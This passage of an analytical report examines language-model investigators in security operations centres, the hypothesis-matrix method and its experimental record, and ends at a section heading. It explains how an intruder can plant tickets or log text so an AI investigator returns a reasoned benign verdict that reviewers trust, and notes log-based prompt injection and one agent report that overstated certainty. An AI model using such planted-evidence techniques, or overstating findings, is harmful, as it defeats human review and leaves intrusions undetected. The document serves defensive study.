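# Structured AI reasoning and false authority in security investigations

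## Who investigates a security alert, and who approves the verdict

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for signs of intrusion, works out what each sign means and responds to real intrusions. Most of its work begins with an alert, an automatic notice that some activity matched a rule or departed from the usual pattern. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 people who work in security operations, run by the training company SANS Institute. When asked what prompts their centre to act, 86% of respondents named alerts from security software on individual machines, 78% named alerts from the central platform that collects the organisation's logs, and 77% named problems that users report.

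*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes a university security operations centre where researchers worked as entry-level analysts and students make up the first tier. A first-tier analyst claims an alert, gathers some background, writes up the findings, and either closes the alert as a false positive or passes it on. Second-tier analysts have wider access to internal systems and take the cases that the first tier cannot settle. Managers review the incident reports. Most alerts are false alarms, but an analyst must still work through several separate tools before closing each ticket.

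Suppose an administrator's account logs in from an unfamiliar machine and triggers an alert. An analyst first does triage, which means judging how urgent the alert is and whether it needs a closer look. This one does, because an administrator's account can change almost anything. The analyst then checks the record of running programs and finds an approved maintenance tool. The ticketing system holds a change ticket whose time matches the login. Technical staff file these tickets before they alter a system. The evidence fits either an administrator doing planned work from a new laptop or an intruder who has the administrator's password and knows how the organisation runs its maintenance. The analyst decides on a verdict, a colleague or manager reviews it, and if both accept that the activity was harmless, the centre closes the case.

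A wrong "malicious" verdict usually comes to light because someone has to isolate a machine or lock an account, and its owner complains. A wrong benign verdict (the conclusion that an alert reflects harmless activity) prompts no such action or complaint. If review doesn't catch the error, the result is a false closure, in which the intruder stays and the centre's records show that it has already investigated the alert.

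### What a language-model investigator reads and returns

A language-model investigator takes over gathering the evidence and writing it up. It connects a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to the centre's own search tools and runs in a loop. The model writes a short plan and issues a query, the tool returns the results as text, and the model uses them to write its next plan. Engineers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

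Banstola and colleagues built such an agent for the university SOC and include a trace of one real case. The alert was about an internal machine communicating with an outside server that intruders were thought to use to control infected computers. The agent pulled the network logs and checked the server's reputation on VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many scanning engines. It then searched a second log store for the machine's internal address, used the network's address assignment records to identify the device, and found the owner in the staff directory. The agent reported that the machine was likely compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

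The researchers count the case as a success, and it probably was one, but the wording became more certain along the way. Seventeen of 95 engines had flagged the server's domain name, and none had flagged its numeric address. The final report called the domain a "confirmed" host for the malicious software. The same sentence gave the count of 17 out of 95, but the report's summary left out the clean result for the address.

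*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a wider range of material: recorded network traffic, copies of a computer's memory, suspicious documents, phishing emails and server logs. Tool output can exceed what a model can take in at once, so the paper's agent splits long output into segments and has a model summarise them in order, carrying each summary forward into the next. The investigator then reasons from the summaries. A detail lost in the summaries will also be missing from the final report, however careful the later steps are.

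The best model in that test answered every question correctly in 8 of 25 incident scenarios. The strongest models tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, date from 2025, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do. Jajodia and colleagues also assume that the evidence is intact, so their scores measure how well a model reads records that haven't been tampered with. That assumption matters more here than the age of the models, and testing newer models would not change it.

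The investigator can report the result in several forms. The shortest is a bare verdict, which for the administrator's login would be the word "benign", perhaps with a confidence score. A reviewer who doubted it would have to start the investigation again.

A step-by-step rationale also shows how the verdict was reached. It might note the unfamiliar machine, report the search for planned work, cite the change ticket and the approved tool, and conclude that the login belonged to scheduled maintenance. The rationale may be a reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces while working toward an answer and which the reader sees in full or as a summary, or it may be an account the model writes for the reader after the investigation. The university agent's report is a rationale of this kind. It contains a verdict, the reasoning, the evidence and recommendations, and the agent's instructions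 require the raw logs and tool outputs in separate sections.

The most elaborate form is a hypothesis matrix, a table that marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each candidate explanation. Here the columns would be "planned maintenance" and "intruder with a stolen password", and the rows would be the login, the ticket and the tool. The layout comes from the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a procedure Richards Heuer devised for intelligence analysts. A matrix shows the rejected explanation beside the accepted one, which a rationale doesn't have to do.

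All of these can include the same verdict based on the same evidence. In the running example, the model returns "benign" each time, and only the amount of visible work differs.

### Why an intruder can write to the record

An investigator, human or machine, almost always works from records of an event, and many of those records take their content from whoever was active on the system. A process record lists the programs that ran, so anyone who controls an account can add to it by running one. If an intruder runs the organisation's own maintenance tool, the entry looks like maintenance. A login record shows which account was used, but not who used it. Tickets are even more exposed because staff type them in free text. An intruder with access to the ticketing system can file one, and an intruder who can only read tickets can wait for a genuine one and act within its time window. An intruder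 with enough control over a machine can also alter or delete the logs stored there.

A log is harder for an intruder to manipulate when a separate system writes and stores it under accounts the intruder does not control. Judging any piece of evidence therefore requires knowing where it came from and who could have written or altered it. An excerpt pasted into a report usually lacks that information, and a line from a protected log looks much like one from a compromised laptop.

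A harmless case at the university shows how outside text can influence an agent's verdict. A request from outside contained the word "Reverse" followed by a bracket, which resembles a database command, so it triggered an alert for a possible attack on a web server's database. Banstola and colleagues report that their agent took the matching signature and the VirusTotal detections as strong evidence, called the alert malicious, and recommended isolating the machine. The analyst reviewing the report told the agent to look at the actual traffic. The request was for an ordinary image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

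A string of characters from a stranger's request entered the log and affected the verdict, although nobody was trying to deceive anyone and the error was towards alarm, the opposite of what an intruder would want. The agent corrected the error when the reviewer sent it back to the underlying record. Nothing in the account suggests that a closer reading of the agent's argument would have led to the same correction. However, the reviewer had helped build the tool, and so was more familiar with its behaviour than most analysts would be.

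### How much the tools decide

The fullest picture of how practitioners use language-model tools comes from their discussions with one another. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the SOUPS conference on usable security, analysed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025, nearly all from the forum r/cybersecurity. Of the 373 posts that showed whether the writer had adopted these tools, 200 described active use, 123 described evaluation or curiosity, and 50 described neither. Active use rose from 27% of such posts between November 2023 and September 2024 to 58% over the next eleven months, although the earlier figure is based on only 26 posts.

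Analysts who use a model don't necessarily let it judge alerts. Among posts about adopted uses, 28% were about writing scripts and search queries and 26% were about reports and documentation, compared with 18% about triage and incident response. Nath and colleagues suggest that analysts prefer tasks whose output they can control and check easily. They can run a script to see whether it works, but they can't test a verdict on an alert that way.

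The posts describe very different amounts of freedom for models that take part in investigations. Many analysts use the model to correlate data and propose explanations, but make the decision themselves. In other centres, the model makes a first assessment and a person approves or rejects it before anything happens. One senior analyst with such a pipeline reported that average triage time had fallen from around 45 minutes to under two, and that the team does not let the model take actions. Only five posts described fully autonomous handling. In one, a chief information security officer wrote that the system isolates machines and disables suspicious accounts by itself.

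One practitioner's team takes an approach between human approval and full autonomy. Models assess its noisy, low-impact alerts, and a person sees only the outliers. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it matters for false closures because a person may never review a benign verdict on one of these alerts. An organisation can truthfully say that humans are in charge of every response and still let a model close cases, since closing a case looks like not responding.

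The Reddit posts are imperfect evidence. The researchers could not verify anyone's job, one workplace may appear in several posts, and Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than their colleagues, so the adoption figures may well be too high. The posts also stop in September 2025.

Newer surveys suggest wider use of AI, often outside any defined workflow. In the June 2026 survey, SANS Institute found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools and that 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43%, Crowley reports, use them without one. These figures cover older machine-learning products as well as language models, and the survey had sponsors. In a separate SANS survey of 536 practitioners on AI, active use in cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in one year. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* adds from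 the same survey that 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in threat detection and response, up from 45% in 2025, and that two-thirds said AI guidance had misled them at least once.

Vendors' polls give very different figures for AI use in security teams. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, cites research by the security firm Flashpoint that found only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. A poll of 534 security and IT leaders by Strike48, a start-up in the field, found that 74% had AI agents in their SOC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. The two firms asked different people about different things, and neither headline figure is strong evidence. In Strike48's more useful breakdown of autonomy, 30% of teams say they let agents act with high or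 full autonomy, 23% let them act within set boundaries, and 47% have people carry out the actions or approve them in advance. If these figures are roughly right, full autonomy is no longer as unusual as it was in the Reddit posts, but human approval is still the most common arrangement.

The main appeal of using an agent is saving time, but the evidence for this is weaker than the enthusiasm suggests. Banstola and colleagues worked eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with their agent, and report an average saving of about 40%. Their listed times add up to roughly 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving closer to 36%. The agent more than halved the time on the four tickets the researcher had already worked by hand, but the total times were almost the same on the four where the agent went first. The researchers acknowledge that the case is already familiar the second time.

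The same caution applies to review. A reviewer who has not worked the case saves time only by relying on the agent's report, and loses some of that time with each record they recheck. Several practitioners in the Reddit study complained about this lost time. One said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as on actual incidents.

So a good deal depends on what the reviewer does with the page. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge", a danger that lies as much with the reader as with the tool. Buyers are asking for more documentation. In the Strike48 poll, 53% wanted a full audit trail of every action and the data behind it before they would trust an agent with more autonomy. An audit trail helps a suspicious reviewer check the work, but it can also make a busy reviewer feel that the work has already been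 checked.

In the example of the administrator's login, the reviewer sees a verdict of "benign", a change ticket that matches the time, and an approved tool. The report gives either no explanation, a tidy chain of steps, or a completed matrix. If an intruder arranged the ticket and chose the tool, the verdict is wrong in all three versions. Does the form of the report help the reviewer catch the error, or only make the reviewer more willing to accept the verdict?

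## What a hypothesis matrix shows and what it assumes

A hypothesis matrix has a pedigree that a bare verdict or a step-by-step rationale lacks. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986 for colleagues at the Central Intelligence Agency, turning findings from cognitive psychology into advice for analysts. Its eighth chapter sets out the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the method that uses this matrix. In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, the United States made structured techniques of this kind mandatory in intelligence analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, note that ACH appears in the American government's primer on analytic methods and in a British defence handbook. They find its popularity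 surprising because so few people had tested it.

Heuer was worried about satisficing, a term from decision research for taking the first answer that seems good enough. An analyst picks an explanation that looks likely, finds that the evidence supports it, and stops. In the case of the administrator's login, an analyst who suspects planned maintenance finds the matching ticket and closes the alert without checking whether other explanations fit the evidence equally well, as they may for most of it.

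### Heuer's eight steps

ACH begins with a list of hypotheses. Heuer wants people with different backgrounds to name every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges which are likely, because psychologists have found that people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities. If nobody thinks of the correct explanation, the analysis can't arrive at it. Heuer also distinguishes a disproved hypothesis, which positive evidence contradicts, from an unproven one, which lacks support. He advises analysts to keep considering unproven hypotheses, such as deception by an opponent. A well-planned deception leaves little evidence, so an analyst who has seen no sign of one shouldn't rule it out without a systematic search.

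The second step is to list the evidence, which for Heuer includes the analyst's own assumptions and anything that should be there but isn't. If the login was planned maintenance, the work should have left traces, such as changed settings on the server named in the ticket. An analyst would look for those traces and record their absence if they were missing.

In the third step, the analyst fills in the matrix one row at a time, judging each item of evidence against every hypothesis before moving on to the next. The aim is to find diagnostic evidence, which is much more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer gives the example of a high temperature, which is a good sign that a patient is ill but a poor guide to which illness it is. In the fourth step, the analyst rewords or merges hypotheses where the rows suggest it, and moves evidence with no diagnostic value to a separate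 list.

In the fifth step, the analyst works down the columns, looking at each hypothesis as a whole and counting the marks against it. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely, though Heuer calls this only a rough ranking.

Heuer counts minuses rather than pluses because anyone can compile a long list of facts consistent with a reasonable hypothesis, and the same facts may be consistent with its rivals. A ticket, an approved tool and ten more signs of routine work would all fit planned maintenance, but they would also fit an intruder imitating it. A single fact that is inconsistent with a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. People naturally give more weight to what supports their view, so Heuer asks them to work against that habit.

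The argument borrows from the philosophy of science, particularly Karl Popper's claim that evidence can refute a general theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white. The hypotheses in a security investigation are about a single event, and records seldom refute them conclusively. If the administrator was on holiday at the time of the login, planned maintenance becomes less likely, but administrators do sometimes work on holiday. Because a minus in the matrix usually means "less likely", it matters how much less likely the evidence makes the hypothesis.

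Three steps remain after the count. In the sixth, the analyst goes back to the few items on which the conclusion depends and asks what would follow if they were wrong or misleading. Heuer recommends returning to the original sources, and suggests considering the motive, opportunity and means for deception from the deceiver's point of view. In the seventh step, the analyst reports how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones. In the eighth, the analyst names future observations that would show events taking a different course.

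Only the third, fourth and fifth steps produce the matrix. An investigator can skip the search for hypotheses that comes before them and the challenge to the key evidence that comes after them, and still return a complete and correctly counted matrix. A reviewer who sees only the matrix cannot tell whether the investigator did either.

### The same evidence as odds

Probability theory offers a standard against which to compare the method. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, is simplest when written in odds:

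posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratios

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis relative to another before the analyst considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio for an item of evidence is the probability of seeing it if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. If the ratio is 1, the item is equally probable either way and doesn't change the odds. The further the ratio is from 1, the more diagnostic the evidence.

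The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose alerts like the administrator's login include one intrusion for every nine benign events. The prior odds of intrusion are then 1:9, a probability of 10%. An unfamiliar machine is three times as common in intrusions as in legitimate logins, which raises the odds to 1:3. A matching change ticket exists for 80% of legitimate maintenance logins and, by coincidence, for 4% of intrusions. This ratio of 1/20 lowers the odds to 1:60. The approved tool is half as common in intrusions as in maintenance, which lowers the odds to 1:120. The probability of an intrusion is then 0.8%, so closing the case looks reasonable.

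Now suppose that the intruder can file a ticket and chooses a tool to match it. The ticket and the tool are then as probable in an intrusion as in real maintenance, so both ratios become 1 and the odds stay at 1:3, as they were after accounting for the unfamiliar machine. The probability of an intrusion is 25%, about thirty times the first figure. It would be higher if the intruder always filed a ticket, since real administrators sometimes forget to. The ratio for the ticket would then be above 1, and a matching ticket would be slight evidence of an intrusion.

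An ACH matrix for the case contains only the evidence and the marks in the two columns beside it. The likelihood ratios on the right are for comparison.

| Evidence | Planned maintenance | Intruder with a stolen password | Ratio if the intruder cannot shape the records | Ratio if the intruder can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login from an unfamiliar machine | consistent | consistent | 3 | 3 |
| Matching change ticket | consistent | inconsistent | 1/20 | 1 |
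| Approved maintenance tool | consistent | consistent | 1/2 | 1 |
| Outcome | no inconsistencies | one inconsistency | 0.8% intrusion | 25% intrusion |

These marks are debatable. An intruder can also exploit a genuine ticket, so a careful analyst could mark that row "consistent" in both columns, and then the matrix wouldn't separate the hypotheses at all. ACH doesn't settle this, because it never defines consistency. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that some analysts may take the word to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, others the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and others a general sense that the two match. Under any of these readings, the marks are the same at 0.8% and at 25% unless somebody asks who could have written the ticket.

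The table also shows how the fourth step can remove useful evidence. The unfamiliar machine is the only item that points towards an intrusion, and it triples the odds of one. But the analyst marks it "consistent" with both hypotheses, because an administrator may well have a new laptop. A row with the same mark in every column looks as if it has no diagnostic value, so an analyst following the instructions would remove it.

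ACH leaves out base rates (how common each explanation is before anyone examines the case). If only one alert in a thousand were an intrusion, the unfamiliar machine, together with a ticket and a tool that the intruder had arranged, would give a 0.3% probability of intrusion instead of 25%, but the matrix would look the same. Base rates can therefore lower an analyst's concern as well as raise it.

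ACH also ignores supporting evidence. A likelihood ratio compares how well both hypotheses predict the evidence, so an item that strongly favours one of them counts even if it doesn't contradict the other. Under Heuer's rule, such an item adds nothing to the count. The rule agrees with Bayes' theorem when a hypothesis makes the evidence impossible, because no other evidence can then raise that hypothesis's probability above zero. In other cases, analysts have to judge how serious each inconsistency is, and ACH software weights the inconsistencies to help with this. In the scoring scheme that Karvetski and Mandel took from a widely used program, a hypothesis loses four points for a "very inconsistent" mark if the evidence is credible and relevant and one point if it is neither, while a "consistent" mark is always worth zero.

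The Bayesian calculation can also go wrong, because multiplying the ratios is correct only if the items are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. The ticket and the tool are not independent if one intruder chose both to look like maintenance. A careful calculation treats them as a single piece of evidence, but ACH includes no guidance on this. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment they ran with Daniel Irwin, in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

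Heuer's chapter comes close to the Bayesian method. As an optional refinement, he suggests replacing the plus or minus in each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. An analyst who did that would have the likelihoods and lack only the prior odds. But the plain marks are easier to fill in and read, and they are the form most people would recognise as ACH.

### Explanations that nobody listed

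The count of minuses ranks only the hypotheses in the table. If the true explanation isn't among them, a wrong one ranks first, and nothing in the layout shows this. The missing explanation may be innocent, such as a contractor using the administrator's account with a permission that nobody recorded. In the running example, the omission that matters is an intruder who can write to the ticket system. The matrix has a column for an intruder, but the marks in it apply to one who steals a password and can't alter the organisation's records.

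Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one intruder in ten can file tickets and choose a tool to match, and that the other nine can't. Each kind needs its own column in the matrix. The evidence multiplies the prior odds by 3/40 for intruders without access, as in the first calculation, and by 3 for those with access. Adding the resulting odds gives about 1:24, or a 4% chance of an intrusion, which is nearly five times the original 0.8%. About four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from the kind of intruder that the original matrix left out.

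A hypothesis matrix also assumes that none of the suspects created or altered the evidence, and listing more hypotheses doesn't remove that assumption. An analyst can list five kinds of intruder and still rate every piece of evidence as though a neutral party had written it. Heuer warns in his closing checklist, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, that assumptions may drive a conclusion by determining how the analyst interprets the evidence. His examples concern another country's interests and customs. In a security investigation, the assumption might be that only staff file tickets.

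ACH allows for planted evidence. Heuer tells analysts to keep deception on the list of hypotheses and to question key sources in the sixth step. He also suggests adding a scale to the matrix for how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake each item, and whether anyone had a reason to. But this scale is optional, and the basic matrix that people copy from the method doesn't include it. Heuer intends it for cases where deception is "a serious issue", so the analyst has to decide beforehand that a case is one of them.

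Analysts might also leave deception out for a practical reason. An intruder who arranged the records would have made them look harmless, so the deception hypothesis is consistent with every record the intruder could reach and hardly ever earns a minus. If hypotheses were ranked by minuses alone, deception would tie with "planned maintenance" whenever the records fit maintenance, and a centre that took the tie seriously would never close an alert. Base rates can break the tie, but ACH doesn't include them. Otherwise, the analyst needs evidence the intruder could not have written, which means looking outside the records already in the table.

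### What happened when analysts used it

Dhami and colleagues ran the most direct test on working analysts. Their 50 participants were in training at a British intelligence organisation and had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups of 25. One group took a half-day ACH course and then had to use the method on a problem. The other group solved the same problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

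The analysts had to say which of four tribes a man from an imaginary region belonged to. The tribes make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's people. The analysts read how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or having a job, and which of them the man had. If one treats the characteristics as independent, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 46% for the correct tribe, 31% for the runner-up, and 15% and 8% for the others. The researchers coded the analysts' written work to see how they had reached their answers.

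| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 items of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Took account of how diagnostic the items were | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on key assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |

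The ACH group followed more of the method's steps than the untrained analysts but got the right answer about as often. Only five of the 25 took the most distinctive step, ranking the tribes by the evidence against them. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, as most of the untrained analysts did, which was arguably an improvement because it used more of the information. But the group also neglected useful information about base rates. The tribes differed greatly in size, and ACH training seems to have drawn attention away from this.

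The same analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Because a man belongs to exactly one of the four tribes, his four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. Individual probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, compared with 33 for random guessing. Karvetski and Mandel describe the ACH group as less coherent and marginally less accurate. Chance could explain both gaps, so it is safer to conclude that ACH didn't help than that it did harm.

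ACH did clearly help in one respect. Analysts who used it were much better at rating how useful each characteristic was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 for the other group. Working along the rows apparently taught them which evidence was useful, but they didn't use that knowledge. In the ACH group, analysts who rated the evidence well were no more accurate than those who rated it badly, whereas in the other group they were more accurate.

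With only 50 people split into groups, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 20 percentage points in correct answers. The problem was also unusually neat, with every hypothesis listed and every piece of evidence expressed as a percentage. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a murky one, but this is only partly convincing, because the neat problem left out the work that ACH was supposed to improve, such as thinking of explanations that nobody had mentioned. It also ruled out deception. The instructions said that the man had been given a truth serum, so participants didn't have to ask whether the evidence was truthful.

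Karvetski and Mandel came closer to that question by varying how far people could trust their sources. They recruited 227 Canadian university graduates online, not selected for experience in intelligence, and gave them six graffiti cases. In each case, the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist, and the evidence was a background check and statements from two informants. Each informant had a grade from a code used by NATO, ranging from a completely reliable source with completely credible information down to a source whose reliability nobody could judge. The study compared a control group, which had no set method, with an ACH group, which worked through a version of the usual software.

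The cases had no known right answer, so the researchers tested whether people's conclusions followed from their own beliefs. Before seeing any cases, participants said how probable they took each grade of evidence to be. For example, a participant might read "likely" as 75%, trust a weak informant 55% of the time and trust a strong one 95% of the time. If a background check finds that the suspect is "likely" a street artist, the odds start at 3:1. A weak informant who agrees raises them to about 3.7:1, and a strong informant who says the suspect is in a gang divides them by 19. The participant should then give a 16% probability that the suspect is a street artist, and the researchers compared that figure with the participant's answer.

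The ACH group's conclusions were no closer than the control group's to the Bayesian answers implied by their own beliefs. Both groups were far too cautious. Their conclusions averaged 13 percentage points from an even chance, when their beliefs implied 33. Some of the cases were mirror images with the labels swapped. People using ACH were slightly less consistent across these cases, with an inconsistency of 22 points against 18 for the control group, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

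The finding most relevant to planted evidence is that the content of a claim influenced participants' marks in the ACH matrices even when they had given its source a low grade themselves. A claim from an informant they thought was right only half the time should have favoured neither hypothesis, but it favoured whatever it asserted, with about 30% of the force of completely trustworthy evidence. Karvetski and Mandel warn that three such informants might therefore cancel out one good one. They collected no matrix marks from the control group, so they can't say whether ACH causes the problem or merely fails to correct it.

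The unreliable informants in the graffiti experiment made their claims independently, while an intruder would want every record to agree. The participants also had each source's grade printed beside the evidence. An analyst usually has to work out how far to trust a change ticket, so the experiment probably understates the difficulty.

Other experiments tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith (2019) found no reduction in an intelligence scenario, and that ACH also did not stop the order of the evidence from affecting people's judgment. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues in which ACH reduced the bias among people with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. The experiment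 had only 24 participants.

A later experiment tested the layout separately from the procedure. In it, 161 students and staff at a British university saw the same evidence in one of three forms: an ACH-style grid, a grid turned on its side so that each hypothesis had a row, or a paragraph of text for each hypothesis. Most of those who saw the ACH-style grid or the text relied on supporting evidence alone, while most of those who saw the turned grid did not. When the credibility ratings of the evidence changed, about three-quarters of each group changed their answer to match, so a table that sets evidence against hypotheses does not seem to make people more alert to weak sources than prose does.

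The companion experiment gave the ACH-style grid to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets without telling them to follow ACH. Two-thirds of them weighed evidence on both sides, and 98% of those responded to a change in the evidence's credibility. Nine participants relied only on evidence against each hypothesis, as Heuer's rule prescribes, and only three of them responded. Nine people are too few to draw a conclusion from, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who gives no weight to supporting evidence has little reason to react when it turns out to be doubtful.

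### The matrix as a record of the reasoning

A defender of ACH can accept most of these results but argue that they miss the method's purpose. Heuer never promised that counting minuses would find the truth. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," he writes, and he advises analysts who disagree with the matrix to work out which factor is missing and add it. On this view, the method is useful because it makes analysts spend time on explanations they would have neglected and leaves an audit trail that others can follow.

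The experiment with the four tribes gives some support to the claim about a wider search. More of the ACH group used all the evidence, and far more of them questioned their assumptions. Some of that difference arose because only their instructions included checking assumptions. The procedure was still useful, since 15 of the 25 people made a check that almost nobody makes unprompted. The other ten skipped it, although they had just taken the course and had the steps in front of them. Questioning the key evidence is also the step where Heuer placed the search for deception.

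The experiment did not test whether ACH helps an analyst think of an explanation that nobody has supplied, such as an intruder with access to the ticketing system. The instructions named all four tribes, and nearly everyone in both groups listed them.

The matrix did worse as an audit trail. Nine of the 25 analysts in the ACH group gave a final conclusion that didn't match their own revised matrix, and only one of the 25 applied the scoring marks consistently. In the control group, all 16 analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow reached conclusions that matched it. For more than a third of the ACH group, then, a supervisor could have checked every cell of the matrix and learned little about why the analyst chose a particular tribe.

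The defender can also fairly reply that a matrix has more explicit parts than a page of notes, so its contradictions are easier to find in an audit. If the table favours one tribe and the conclusion names another, a supervisor can ask why, but only after recounting the marks and comparing them with the conclusion. This check would not catch a false closure like the one in the running example, where the marks agree with the verdict and the error is in how much weight the ticket was given.

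The ACH label also does not guarantee that the author followed Heuer's procedure. Dhami and colleagues found that the British handbook's version of ACH involves scoring how likely each item would be under each hypothesis and then adding up the scores. This can rank the hypotheses differently from Heuer's method, which counts inconsistencies. An organisation may therefore sincerely believe that it is using ACH when it is using a different method.

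Better documentation seems possible. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Murukannaiah and colleagues, who added a structured set of arguments to ACH, so that users had to write out their conclusions, the premises behind them and critical questions about both. Among the twenty students who took part, those who used the extended version stated more of their assumptions, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. Dhami and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether they were also right more often. Still, the extra questions address the gap in the administrator's case better than another row of marks would. Once someone has written down the premise "Only staff can file a change ticket", a reviewer can check it.

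These experiments all tested people, and some of the faults they found are specific to people. Heuer devised the matrix partly because few people can keep three to seven hypotheses in mind at once, a limit that hardly applies to a language model with the whole table in its context. A model may also skip fewer steps than a trainee after a half-day course, or apply its marks more evenly. But the table would still have the same gaps. Even if a model filled in every cell with perfect consistency, it would produce the same matrix for the administrator's login at 0.8% and at 25%, unless it had also found out who could write to the ticketing system.

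## How planted evidence becomes a reasoned verdict

An intruder can mislead an AI investigator without tampering with it, by filing a change ticket before logging in. The model finds the ticket through an ordinary search, weighs it against the other records and returns "benign" with its reasons. The intruder's claim that this was planned work then reaches the reviewer as a finding of the investigation. This is laundering, which makes a conclusion the intruder engineered look like the result of independent, rigorous analysis. The name comes from money laundering, in which criminal income passes through ordinary businesses to look like their earnings.

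The argument that laundering makes false closures more likely has five premises:

1. An intruder can shape some of the evidence.
2. The model weighs that evidence without discounting it for provenance (where it came from and who could have written or altered it).
3. The report presents the result as independent analysis.
4. Reviewers trust the report because of its form.
5. Reviewers who trust the report check less.

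Premises 1 and 2 explain how a wrong benign verdict arises, and premises 3 to 5 explain why it might survive review. If each premise holds often enough, reviewers will close some intrusion cases that they would have kept open if they had seen the verdict without its reasoning or had been more suspicious.

Premises 4 and 5 are claims about people, so tests on models can't establish them. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that help examine seized computers, argues that human review fails when the model reads material that the examiner doesn't because there is so much of it. This is plausible, but no examiner reviewed the output in the paper's tests. Researchers can test premises 1 to 3, which concern records, models and reports, without a reviewer.

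### How laundering differs from other failures

The university agent mistook an image file's name for a database command by accident, since nobody had arranged the log to cause the error. Accidental errors can lead to both false alarms and missed attacks, and better models should make fewer of them. Planted evidence always pushes the verdict towards "benign", and an intruder can improve it as the models improve. The two kinds of error may look identical in a single report.

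Laundering also differs from the attack studied in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), which hides instructions to the model in a log. Planted evidence contains no instructions, and it works on a model that does exactly what its operator asked.

An attacker who can edit the explanation after the model writes it can influence the reviewer more directly, but this requires control of the model's output or the system that delivers it. Laundering requires access only to the records. Studies in which researchers rewrite explanations to make wrong answers persuasive test how readers respond, which bears on premise 4, but not whether planted evidence would lead a model to write such an explanation by itself.

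Laundering is easiest to confuse with an unfaithful trace. A faithful trace shows what led the model to its answer, and models do not reliably produce one. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted short pieces of reasoning into the traces of three models, which reliably changed the answers. When the inserted reasoning was extreme and the models were asked to explain their changed answers, more than 90% of the explanations left it out and gave unrelated reasons instead. This is a problem for anyone who relies on traces, but solving it would not stop laundering.

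Suppose the model's trace for the administrator's login cites the change ticket and the approved tool and concludes that the work was planned. The trace describes both records correctly, and both influenced the verdict. A researcher could confirm the ticket's influence by deleting it and seeing whether the verdict changed. The trace would pass any test of faithfulness because it shows what the model relied on, but it doesn't show whether the ticket could be trusted. The verdict would still be wrong, because the intruder filed the ticket.

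### Premise 1: what an intruder can write

Premise 1 clearly holds for an intruder with the administrator's account, and to some extent for an outsider too. Pandey and Bhujang consider a remote attacker with no account and no access to the internal network. Even this attacker chooses which web address to request, what the browser reports about itself and which username to try, and the server logs all three. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes the same point about cloud storage, where whoever creates or requests a file also supplies its name. The cloud provider should record these details exactly as they arrive, so everyone who reads the log also reads the attacker's words.

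Protecting a log from alteration therefore solves only part of the problem, because the log will also preserve any false statements entered into it. A protected ticket containing "planned maintenance" shows only that someone typed those words.

Premise 1 refers to "some of the evidence", and the amount varies a good deal. Filing a convincing ticket takes more access than sending an odd web request, and many organisations require a second person to approve a ticket. An intruder also needs a field suited to explanations, such as the box where staff give their reason for using emergency access. Controlling a username does little to explain a suspicious login. How far premise 1 holds in a particular case depends on who can write to the few records that would support an innocent explanation.

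### Premise 2: whether the model allows for the source

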